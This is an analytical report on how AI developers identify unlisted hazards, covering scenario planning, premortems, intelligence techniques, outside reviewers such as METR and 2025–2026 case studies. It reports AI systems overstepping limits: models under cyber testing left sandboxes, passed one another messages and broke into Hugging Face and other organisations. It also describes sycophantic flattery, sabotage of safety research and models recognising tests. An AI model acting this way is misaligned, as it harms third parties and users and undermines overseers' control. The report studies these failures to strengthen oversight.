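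Hacking by AI agents fits the argument well. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026, every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated was using the same approach, including people working alone. One criminal group collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Developers therefore had several months between the first published case and widespread use to improve their defences, although the warning didn't stop the method from spreading and the early attacks also had victims.

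The argument fails for sabotage that nobody notices, which is generally what Anthropic's policy means by "irreversible" sabotage. If a model quietly corrupted safety research, the developer's records might contain traces that nobody had recognised as a warning. A weaker model might first make clumsy attempts that would be useful early signs. But if the attempts then stopped, the developer couldn't tell from usage data alone whether newer models had stopped attempting sabotage or had become better at hiding it.

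### Whether findings have to reach the framework

Anthropic's policy mentions threat intelligence as a way to keep assessing jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. This helps the company protect against risks its thresholds already cover, but the policy doesn't require it to reconsider its list of thresholds when it finds a new kind of misuse. When Anthropic Insights turns up violations of the company's rules, staff pass the aggregated data to the Safeguards team as standard practice, but the policy doesn't commit them to considering whether the violations reveal a new threat model.

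Meta's framework came closer, at least in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored. The nearest thing to an outside obligation is the EU Code of Practice, which requires providers to take account of serious incidents and near misses when they list candidate risks. Anthropic has signed the Code and has published detailed cases of large-scale fraud and surveillance, so it would find it hard to leave either off its initial list. It could still decide in the next step that neither is a systemic risk.

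## Scenarios, horizon scanning and intelligence methods

Developers can't use usage data to detect a harm that hasn't started, so someone has to imagine it. Military planners and intelligence agencies have worked on a similar problem for decades, trying to anticipate weapons and attacks that nobody has used against them yet. People who study AI risk have started to borrow their techniques.

### Scenario planning

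In scenario planning, a group describes several different futures instead of forecasting one. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe the version that is standard in many fields. Its main steps are:

1. Choose an issue and a period of time.
2. List the forces that could affect the issue, and group those that influence one another.
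3. For each group, describe the two most extreme outcomes that still seem plausible.
4. Pick the two groups whose outcomes are most uncertain and matter most.
5. Combine their outcomes in a grid, which gives four possible worlds.
6. Write a short account of how each world came about.

A developer can then ask which parts of its framework would stop working in each scenario. For example, it might pick two uncertainties: whether the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and whether AI agents mostly work for one person or deal with other agents.

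| | Agents mostly work for one person | Agents mostly deal with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongest models stay on servers** | Most current safeguards still work | Each developer sees only its own agent's half of a deal, so two agents could cause a harm that neither company notices |
| **Anyone can download them** | Banning accounts no longer stops misuse | Nobody can monitor the deals or switch off the agents |

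The developer gets a candidate hazard from the top right world. A group that had picked the price of computing power and the strictness of regulation would probably have missed it, so the result depends heavily on step 4.

Step 3 has a problem too. Derbyshire, Terje Aven and colleagues argue that people judge what is plausible by what has happened before, which keeps them close to the familiar. They tested this online with 264 people who had degrees but weren't chosen for their expertise. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces behind UK house prices and COVID-19 deaths, along with a recent figure for each, and gave high and low values for a date in 2022. Some were asked for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones.

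For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", depending on how complicated the diagram was, £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising". The results for deaths were less consistent. "Surprising" produced a much wider range than "plausible" among people who saw the simple diagram, but about the same range among those who saw the complicated one.

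Asking for surprising outcomes takes no extra effort, and a provider could try it when writing the scenarios that the EU Code requires. But the experiment is weak evidence that asking for them would help anyone find a new hazard, because participants only had to make the researchers' number more extreme, not think of a new kind of event.

### Horizon scanning and the study of technological surprise

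Horizon scanning continues indefinitely, whereas a scenario exercise usually ends after a few meetings. Scanners collect weak signals, which are early signs of change that mean little by themselves, such as an odd result in a small journal or a new habit among hobbyists. They filter out duplicates and trivia, group what remains, and meet regularly to update a watch list, deciding what to drop, watch or investigate.

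Much of the thinking behind these methods comes from work for the US military. The National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that carried out studies for the government, set out a method for the Defense Intelligence Agency in *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005). Analysts ask which American military capabilities matter most, then take an enemy's point of view and ask which new technologies could threaten those capabilities. They list signs that an enemy is adopting each technology, assess how serious the threat is, set priorities and request any missing intelligence. Because the search starts from a threat model, analysts can miss a technology that threatens something they didn't think to protect.

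Five years later, a committee of the same council looked at why experts miss disruptive technologies. In the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it noted that many of the existing lists came from workshops and surveys of experts, most of them over 40 and from Western, English-speaking countries. It gave several reasons why this was a bad way to look for surprises:

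- A technology is often disruptive because few experts expected it to mature so soon or understood what people would do with it. Methods that look for a consensus therefore tend to leave it out.
- Many disruptions combine familiar technologies from different fields, as smartphones and improvised explosive devices did. A specialist may know only one of the fields.
- Inventors often don't foresee the main uses. The US military built GPS for its own needs, and people now use it to find lost pets.

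An AI company that asks only its own safety researchers to identify new risks has the same problem, probably more severely. So does a developer that uses the Delphi method and keeps only the hazards most of its panel agrees on.

The committee proposed a continuous forecasting system. Members of the public would suggest signals and possible futures, and experts would refine them. The organisers would recruit younger people and people who work in other languages. They would also search journals, and sources such as science fiction and online games, for "wild cards", which are unlikely developments that would have a large effect. Software would gather data and flag outliers, and people would interpret them. The system would keep old forecasts so that users could see which methods had worked.

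Letting everyone contribute brings in a lot of useless material, so the National Research Council suggested using expert moderators. An AI company could use language models for some of this sorting, but a model that throws out strange suggestions would defeat the purpose of letting everyone contribute.

It's hard to say how well a persistent system for forecasting disruptive technologies would work. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) sketched designs and gave evidence that building one was feasible, which is much easier to show than that it would catch surprises. The council's committee examined three existing systems, but the newest, X2, hadn't produced enough data for a meaningful analysis of the technologies it covered.

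### Indicators and warning

Once somebody has described a threat, analysts can decide in advance what they would expect to see as it came closer. This is called indicators and warning, and its product is a list of signs, each tied to a level of concern. In its 2005 method, the National Research Council adapted four levels that the Defense Intelligence Agency had borrowed from weather forecasting. A developer could apply them to the hazard from the scenario grid, agents from different companies causing harm together:

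- **Futures:** someone has described the hazard, but there is no sign of it yet.
- **Watch:** the developer follows new research for early demonstrations.
- **Warning:** agents do it in the developer's own tests.
- **Alert:** it happens among real customers.

The council liked this approach partly because it doesn't require predicting dates, and such predictions are almost always wrong. It also warned that a technology may skip levels, so a developer can't count on getting every warning in order.

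This technique is useful for correcting bad screening decisions. A developer that leaves out a risk because the evidence is immature, as Cohere did with autonomous AI, could publish the signs that would make it reconsider, and outsiders could then check whether those signs had appeared. The technique can't find a hazard that no one has named, because analysts need to know what they are watching for.

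### The premortem and its 30% claim

In a premortem, a team assumes its plan has already failed badly and explains why. The leader describes the failure, each person independently writes down possible causes, and the team then reads them out, combines them and changes the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in business. It makes it acceptable to criticise a plan colleagues like, which may be as valuable as any help it gives people in imagining how the plan could fail.

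Klein and many others cite a finding that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The source is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future*. They asked people to explain imaginary events, and varied whether an event was in the past or future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past or future made little difference.

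The popular claim therefore overstates the result. The researchers looked at how many reasons people gave and what kind they were. They didn't test whether the reasons were correct, and couldn't have for events that never took place. A longer list of reasons is still useful for identifying hazards, because someone can check it afterwards. The study also suggests that the leader should say "this has happened" rather than "this might happen".

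The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in October 2026, applies the pre-mortem method to cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They ask how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-enabled attack. They end with two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may occur.

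The premortem adds detail about whose decisions could make an attack possible, including decisions by organisations that no developer's framework controls. It doesn't add a new category of hazard, since nearly every developer already tracks all three kinds of attack. Its predictions are falsifiable, which is good practice, but they describe how an attack would happen, so nobody can fully score them unless an attack occurs.

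Casper and colleagues chose the disaster before they started, which limits what they could find. A developer looking for unnamed hazards could run a more open version, such as "It is 2029, and we have had to withdraw our main model after it hurt a lot of people. The cause wasn't in our framework. What was it?" No one seems to have measured how well this works, but it would take little effort to try.

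### Checking assumptions and comparing explanations

Intelligence agencies also use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures for making analysts' reasoning more careful. In a key assumptions check, one of the simplest, analysts list everything that has to be true for their conclusion to hold. They ask why they believe each assumption and what could make it false, then separate the well-supported assumptions from the shaky ones.

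Listing assumptions suits risks that a company has already dismissed. For example, the engineers who dismissed open-air gas explosions assumed that small experiments were good enough. If they had written that down, somebody might have asked for a larger experiment. But people can only list assumptions they notice, and they may think the most dangerous ones are too obvious to mention.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is more elaborate. Analysts use it to explain something they have observed:

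1. List the possible explanations and the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a grid and mark whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation.
3. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
4. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour.
5. Check how far the answer depends on a few items, and note what future evidence would change it.

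If a new model takes fewer unrequested actions in its safety audit than the previous one did, it could be safer, it could have recognised the test, or it could have failed to notice the opportunities to misbehave. The lower count doesn't show which explanation is right, but repeating the audit with more obvious opportunities would help the developer find out.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested this technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half had a half-day of training in the technique and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. They also knew how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population.

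The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. The tribes' sizes mattered a lot because, judging from the published probabilities, the 12 facts alone fit the Acanda tribe about as well as the Conda, but the Conda were 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%.

| | Used the technique | Worked as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
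| Considered how telling each item was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did much better than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. The technique made analysts more thorough in some ways, but it has no step for considering population shares, and most of the 25 analysts who used it ignored them. Only five followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation.

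The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one part of the job, because the task named all four tribes. But a developer investigating a strange result has to think of the possible explanations itself, and might leave out the right one.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that, among the same analysts, those who used the technique gave slightly less accurate probabilities, which were also less consistent with one another. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability and then averaged several analysts' answers.

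Welton Chang and colleagues had already explained why structured techniques might disappoint in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argue that biases can go in either direction, so a technique that pushes in only one can overcorrect. Analysts who hear repeated warnings about overconfidence, for example, may become underconfident. They also argue that every extra step gives analysts another chance to be inconsistent. Analysis of competing hypotheses, for instance, requires analysts to judge whether evidence is "consistent" with an explanation but doesn't define the word, so two careful people can fill in the same grid differently.

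Agencies adopted many of these techniques without much testing, and *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found little systematic evaluation of them. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record of the reasoning that others can review. This is a fair point, and AI companies would benefit from better records of why they dropped a risk. But nine of the 25 analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid, and a reviewer who relied on such a grid would misunderstand how the analyst had decided.

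### Tabletop games and the AI 2027 scenarios

In a tabletop game, organisers describe a starting situation and give each player a role, such as the head of an AI company, a government minister or the AI system itself. Each turn, the players choose what to do and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. Everyone discusses the game afterwards. The game produces a record of the decisions people made and the problems they hadn't expected.

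Games have an advantage over scenarios written by a single author because the players react to one another. Someone playing a rival company may release a product early for reasons the organisers never considered. But each game follows only one path, and the facilitator's beliefs about AI strongly affect which moves succeed. If a danger appears in three games out of four, that frequency mostly reflects the organisers and players, and isn't an estimate of the danger's probability.

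The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, drew on about 25 of these games for *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. In the story, an American company uses AI to automate its AI research, then finds signs that its best model is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on, and people eventually lose control of AI and die. In the other, it slows down and switches to models that people can monitor more easily.

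Long before 2025, researchers had described AI that speeds up its own development and AI that sabotages safety work, so the scenarios added detail to known hazards. The most useful detail is that a small group of leaders has to decide whether to stop using the model when the evidence against it is worrying but inconclusive and a foreign rival is close behind. A developer could respond by agreeing in advance how much evidence would be enough to stop, a need that testing the model wouldn't have revealed.

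Governments have sponsored broader exercises. Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for their 2026 report. They think AI progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, perhaps because of shortages of data or energy; continue at its recent rate; or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. These scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, so they don't identify new hazards or add much detail to known ones.

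Scenarios can still help a developer test its procedures. If progress accelerated dramatically, a risk report published every three to six months could describe models the company had already replaced. If progress levelled off, models that anyone can download might catch up with the best private ones, and safeguards that depend on controlling access would matter less. A developer would have to work out these consequences itself, and it might find something new in doing so.

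### Whether vivid stories mislead

Critics of scenarios worry that a good story makes the events it describes seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Derbyshire and colleagues quote, described this bias in 1973, and it can also distort expert panels' estimates. Adding detail makes the problem worse, because a more detailed story is more convincing but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

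The title of *AI 2027* gave many readers the impression that its authors were confident about the year. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

A developer could track the wrong risks if its staff chose them by how well they remembered the scenarios. An engineered pandemic makes a more gripping scenario than a chatbot that slowly makes a small share of its users more isolated, because the chatbot causes nothing dramatic on any particular day. Staff would then choose the pandemic over the chatbot even if the evidence for the chatbot risk were stronger.

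Defenders reply that nobody should read scenarios as predictions. The National Research Council wrote in 2010 that the value of technology forecasting lies in its potential to "minimize surprises", not in predicting the future accurately. On this view, a scenario that never comes true is still useful if it made someone consider a hazard they would have missed.

The reply holds for identification, where including a false candidate does little harm and missing a real one can do a lot, but not for the next steps, analysis and screening, which depend on probabilities. A developer can get most of the benefit by having one group write the scenarios and giving another a plain list of the hazards in them, without the stories, to estimate how likely and severe each one is.

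Scenarios broaden the search for risks only if they cover a wide range of hazards. The Belfer Center's premortem and *AI 2027* both describe in detail dangers that most developers already track. Twenty rough half-page scenarios by people from different fields would probably be a better way to look for hazards that nobody has listed.

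## Who outside the company has a say

The staff who draw up a developer's list of risks often have similar training and read the same papers, so they are likely to miss the same things. People from other fields would write more varied risk scenarios, but most of them don't work at AI companies. Staff also have a commercial reason to drop a risk, because tracking it means more tests and perhaps a later release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders have different incentives, because a catastrophic loss of control would harm them too, but they gain much less than employees do when the company moves faster.

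Staff may also never meet the people a product harms. The users who unknowingly talked to Claude on a Chinese company's dating apps weren't Anthropic's customers and had no reason to complain to it. A psychiatrist might notice that several patients have stopped seeing friends since they began talking to a chatbot, while the developer sees only long, pleasant conversations in its records.

### How outsiders can add to the list

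| Channel | Who starts it | What outsiders see | Must the developer answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The developer | Whatever it shares | No |
| EU scientific panel | The panel | Documents the Commission obtains for it | Yes, if the Commission demands information |
| Government AI institutes | Usually both, by agreement | Models, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually not |
| Expert councils | The developer | Whatever it brings to them | No |
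| Frontier Model Forum | Any member company | What other members share | No |
| Public deliberation | A developer or a nonprofit | Background material | No |
| Staff reports | An employee | What the employee sees at work | Yes, for some reports |
| External review | Usually the developer | Confidential reports, sometimes internal data | Usually not |

At the Seoul summit in 2024, the companies promised to set their thresholds for severe risks "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. This promise applies only after a company has chosen which risks need thresholds. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks and judging their frameworks, so a company that involves none of them can keep this promise by saying so.

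Under the EU Code, interviews with experts and lay people are optional, and the provider chooses whom to interview. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, has more influence. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, they can send the Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then investigate. Signatories also have to consider relevant information from the panel when they list their candidate risks. The panel could therefore get a risk such as emotional dependence onto every signatory's list of candidates, though a provider could still decide that the risk isn't systemic.

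Government institutes mostly test for risks that developers already track, but they sometimes find something else. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October. Loss of control was already a familiar category of risk, and the institute added evidence and a new scenario to it.

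OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. OpenAI chose the members and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. About two weeks later, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests. The council probably wasn't the main cause, since OpenAI had already been working with more than 170 mental health experts. Adding the test also didn't make emotional reliance a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

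Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This should help when one company knows about a hazard another has missed. But the members are all developers with similar commercial interests, so the Forum is a poor substitute for an outside view.

The public has had the least influence. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them. A prominent concern was overreliance on technology that people don't understand well, which most frameworks still don't include as a category. Lay people can describe which harms they would consider serious, a judgment the company may otherwise make for them, even though they can't judge how likely a model is to sabotage its own training.

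Employees, though insiders, can take a concern past the managers who dismissed it. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, promises to investigate, and bars contract terms that would stop them raising safety concerns in public. But omitting fraud from the policy's table isn't a breach, so an employee who wants it added can't use this process to force an investigation. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

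### What METR's reviews changed

External review is the best-documented of these channels, mainly because METR publishes its reviews of Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and made staff available for interviews.

The review most relevant to risk identification, published in May 2026, covers the automated research section of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't close to fully automating AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that AI could speed up research enormously before automating all of it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the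 results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic could show that full automation was far off and still miss this danger.

METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for using AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that models would automate AI research first, but if they automated a different field first, Anthropic's tests could miss it.

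Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", meaning below 50%. Five initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

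METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

To judge whether the review changed Anthropic's approach, it helps to put the events in order:

- **31 March 2025:** Anthropic splits its existing threshold for AI research into two levels, one for AI that can fully automate entry-level research work and one for AI that can dramatically accelerate AI progress.
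- **25 March 2026:** METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements.
- **2 April:** Anthropic revises how it defines the automated research threshold.
- **27 April:** METR sends two versions of its review, one of which allows for corrections it expects Anthropic to make.
- **8 May:** METR publishes both versions.
- **8 July:** Anthropic revises the threshold again.

Anthropic had a threshold for a speed-up before full automation a year before METR raised the idea. METR's contribution was to notice that Anthropic's argument in February had left out such a speed-up. The April revision came eight days after METR's list, so the list could have influenced it, but Anthropic attributes both revisions to further discussion and doesn't mention METR.

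The July revision also narrowed the threshold in one respect. Under the current version, Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It wouldn't do so if progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making it far faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue rather than accelerate. That's defensible, but a large contribution from AI could go uncounted because something else, such as a chip shortage, was holding progress back.

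The clearest effect of the review was a smaller one, on Anthropic's claim about the survey. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim and removed its criticism of it from the updated version of the review, but kept the objection about acceleration.

METR's next two reviews covered the August Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers can assess the argument for eight sabotage pathways from a report, but they are unlikely to find another pathway without access to the company's data. The review therefore adds little support to Anthropic's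 claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient".

METR had far more access for its November work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic's threshold uses a slightly different comparison, with the pace expected without much help from AI. Still, within six months of METR's May review, the kind of speed-up the February argument had left out had become a practical concern.

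Outside review can also make a company search its own records more carefully. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins during cybersecurity tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR then came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

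### Whether embedded assessors can propose a risk

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require limited redactions but can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

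In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR is free to publish, so it can publicly propose a new risk category for Anthropic, and OpenAI's assessors can do the same if the subject falls within their agreed scope. But neither company's announcement gives assessors a formal way to add a category or requires the company to explain a refusal. Anthropic's board must still approve any new row in the policy's table.

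The choice of assessors can also affect which risks are proposed. METR mainly studies what AI can do autonomously, and SecureBio studies biological threats, so they are well placed to examine risks that Anthropic already tracks. Psychiatrists or consumer fraud investigators with the same access would probably propose different risks.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to come up with hypotheses and test them, because companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. That would suit risk identification much better than checking a company's answers to its own questions. One way would be to reserve part of each assessor's time for questions the company didn't choose.

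Under its policy for external reviews, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on the quality of its information and reasoning, any disagreements they have, its redactions, and ways to reduce risk. Reviewers could object in their comments that a threat is missing, but they don't have to look for missing threats, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a reply. A full review is compulsory only if the report omits important information and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't done so for the August report.

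### Long lists, limited access and friendly reviewers

A developer can keep outside suggestions manageable by screening each one before committing to build tests and safeguards for it. This matters because companies can reasonably worry that a list open to everyone would never stop growing. Suppose outsiders propose 100 risks. If a full analysis of each took one person six months, the total would be 50 person-years. Spending a day on each would take one person about five months, and most proposals wouldn't need more.

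Most outsiders know little about unreleased models. They need deep access to judge whether an AI could corrupt safety research inside a company, but not to notice that a chatbot is making people lonelier. Even when reviewers get access, their readers may not see the evidence. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose the removal, but outside scientists couldn't check its reasoning on those points.

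A company can easily consult outsiders for show, collecting their suggestions and changing nothing. When US federal agencies propose regulations, they have to respond to significant public comments, and a court can strike down a regulation if they don't. An AI developer could voluntarily publish a similar response to each serious proposal for a new risk, which would let people see whether it had considered the proposal.

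The objection about goodwill is harder to answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, for several reasons. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges also suspects that some of METR's funding comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic, but admits to having no proof for part of this.

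METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it doesn't just tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's May review but didn't. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't seem short of money.

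But Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR's staff know that. Such reviewers may be willing to criticise an argument about a risk the company already tracks, but hesitate to demand that it track an expensive new one. The EU's scientific panel doesn't have this problem, because the AI Act gives it the right to send alerts. However, its members don't work inside the companies.

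## How the procedures did on hazards that have since appeared

Engineers can check a hazard analysis against what later happens at their plant. The equivalent for AI is to take hazards that have since come to light and ask when someone first described each one in print, whether any framework tracked it, what made people notice it, and how long the developer took to change anything. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough of a public record to answer most of these questions.

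### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them excessively, and they posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. It had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before release, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

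The open-ended testing partly worked. The testers noticed a problem that wasn't on the checklist, but OpenAI didn't delay the release to find out what it was.

The hazard wasn't new either. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had measured sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). OpenAI had written about emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card of August 2024, after noticing testers telling the model things like "This is our last day together". In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab on people's emotional use of ChatGPT. On 15 April, ten days before the update, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that mentioned emotional well-being, in a passage on risks handled outside the framework, as something the company was continuing to study.

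A literature review or a look at usage would have revealed this hazard. OpenAI had effectively done both, but it had no step for turning that knowledge into a test.

OpenAI promised sycophancy tests in May and published the scores in the GPT-5 system card in August. It didn't add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests until 27 October, six months after the update and more than 14 months after the earlier system card that described this risk.

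Neither hazard became a tracked category, and it isn't obvious that either should have. Under OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In October, it estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If one in 400 of them came to grave harm, the total would be 3,000, which would arguably meet the definition. Nobody has shown that the rate is near that high, but OpenAI can't rule out the hazard as too small without estimating the rate.

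### Security tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had got into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta in early August and Google in September.

OpenAI's models were supposed to work on their exercises in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet through a shared internal service, left one another messages there, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

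Anthropic's models didn't have to break out of anything, because a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left their internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. The incident at Meta had a similar cause, according to a news report reproduced in Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

OpenAI had early warnings. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. An alert on 19 July led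 OpenAI to discover this a day later. OpenAI's disclosure came 70 days after the first message.

Anthropic looked for similar cases only because OpenAI had published one. It began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic later found another from January. The organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

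One day is very quick for a search nobody had made in the previous six months. Anthropic already had the transcripts but had no reason to check them for this problem. Incident reports are useful because they give other companies such a reason, although the first company to report has to find the problem some other way.

People had worried for decades about AI escaping from a sealed environment, and a small real example had already been published. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for the model o1 described a hacking exercise in which the target machine had failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a misconfigured interface and used it to get the answer. OpenAI didn't consider this dangerous, since the model stayed within the test infrastructure. But much as in 2026, the model couldn't complete its task as intended, kept trying, and used a gap in the test environment.

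### Whether the threat models covered the testing itself

The frameworks covered part of the problem. In its table of cyber risks, OpenAI had warned that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might bypass its sandboxes, the isolated computers in which models run. OpenAI wrote that it could then lose its ability to track and reduce other risks. None of the threat models in the table describes an OpenAI test causing a break-in at an outside organisation.

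The framework's testing rules make the omission worse. They call for the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is a sensible way to learn the most a model can do, but it means evaluators deliberately run the model at its most dangerous and depend heavily on the sandbox to contain it.

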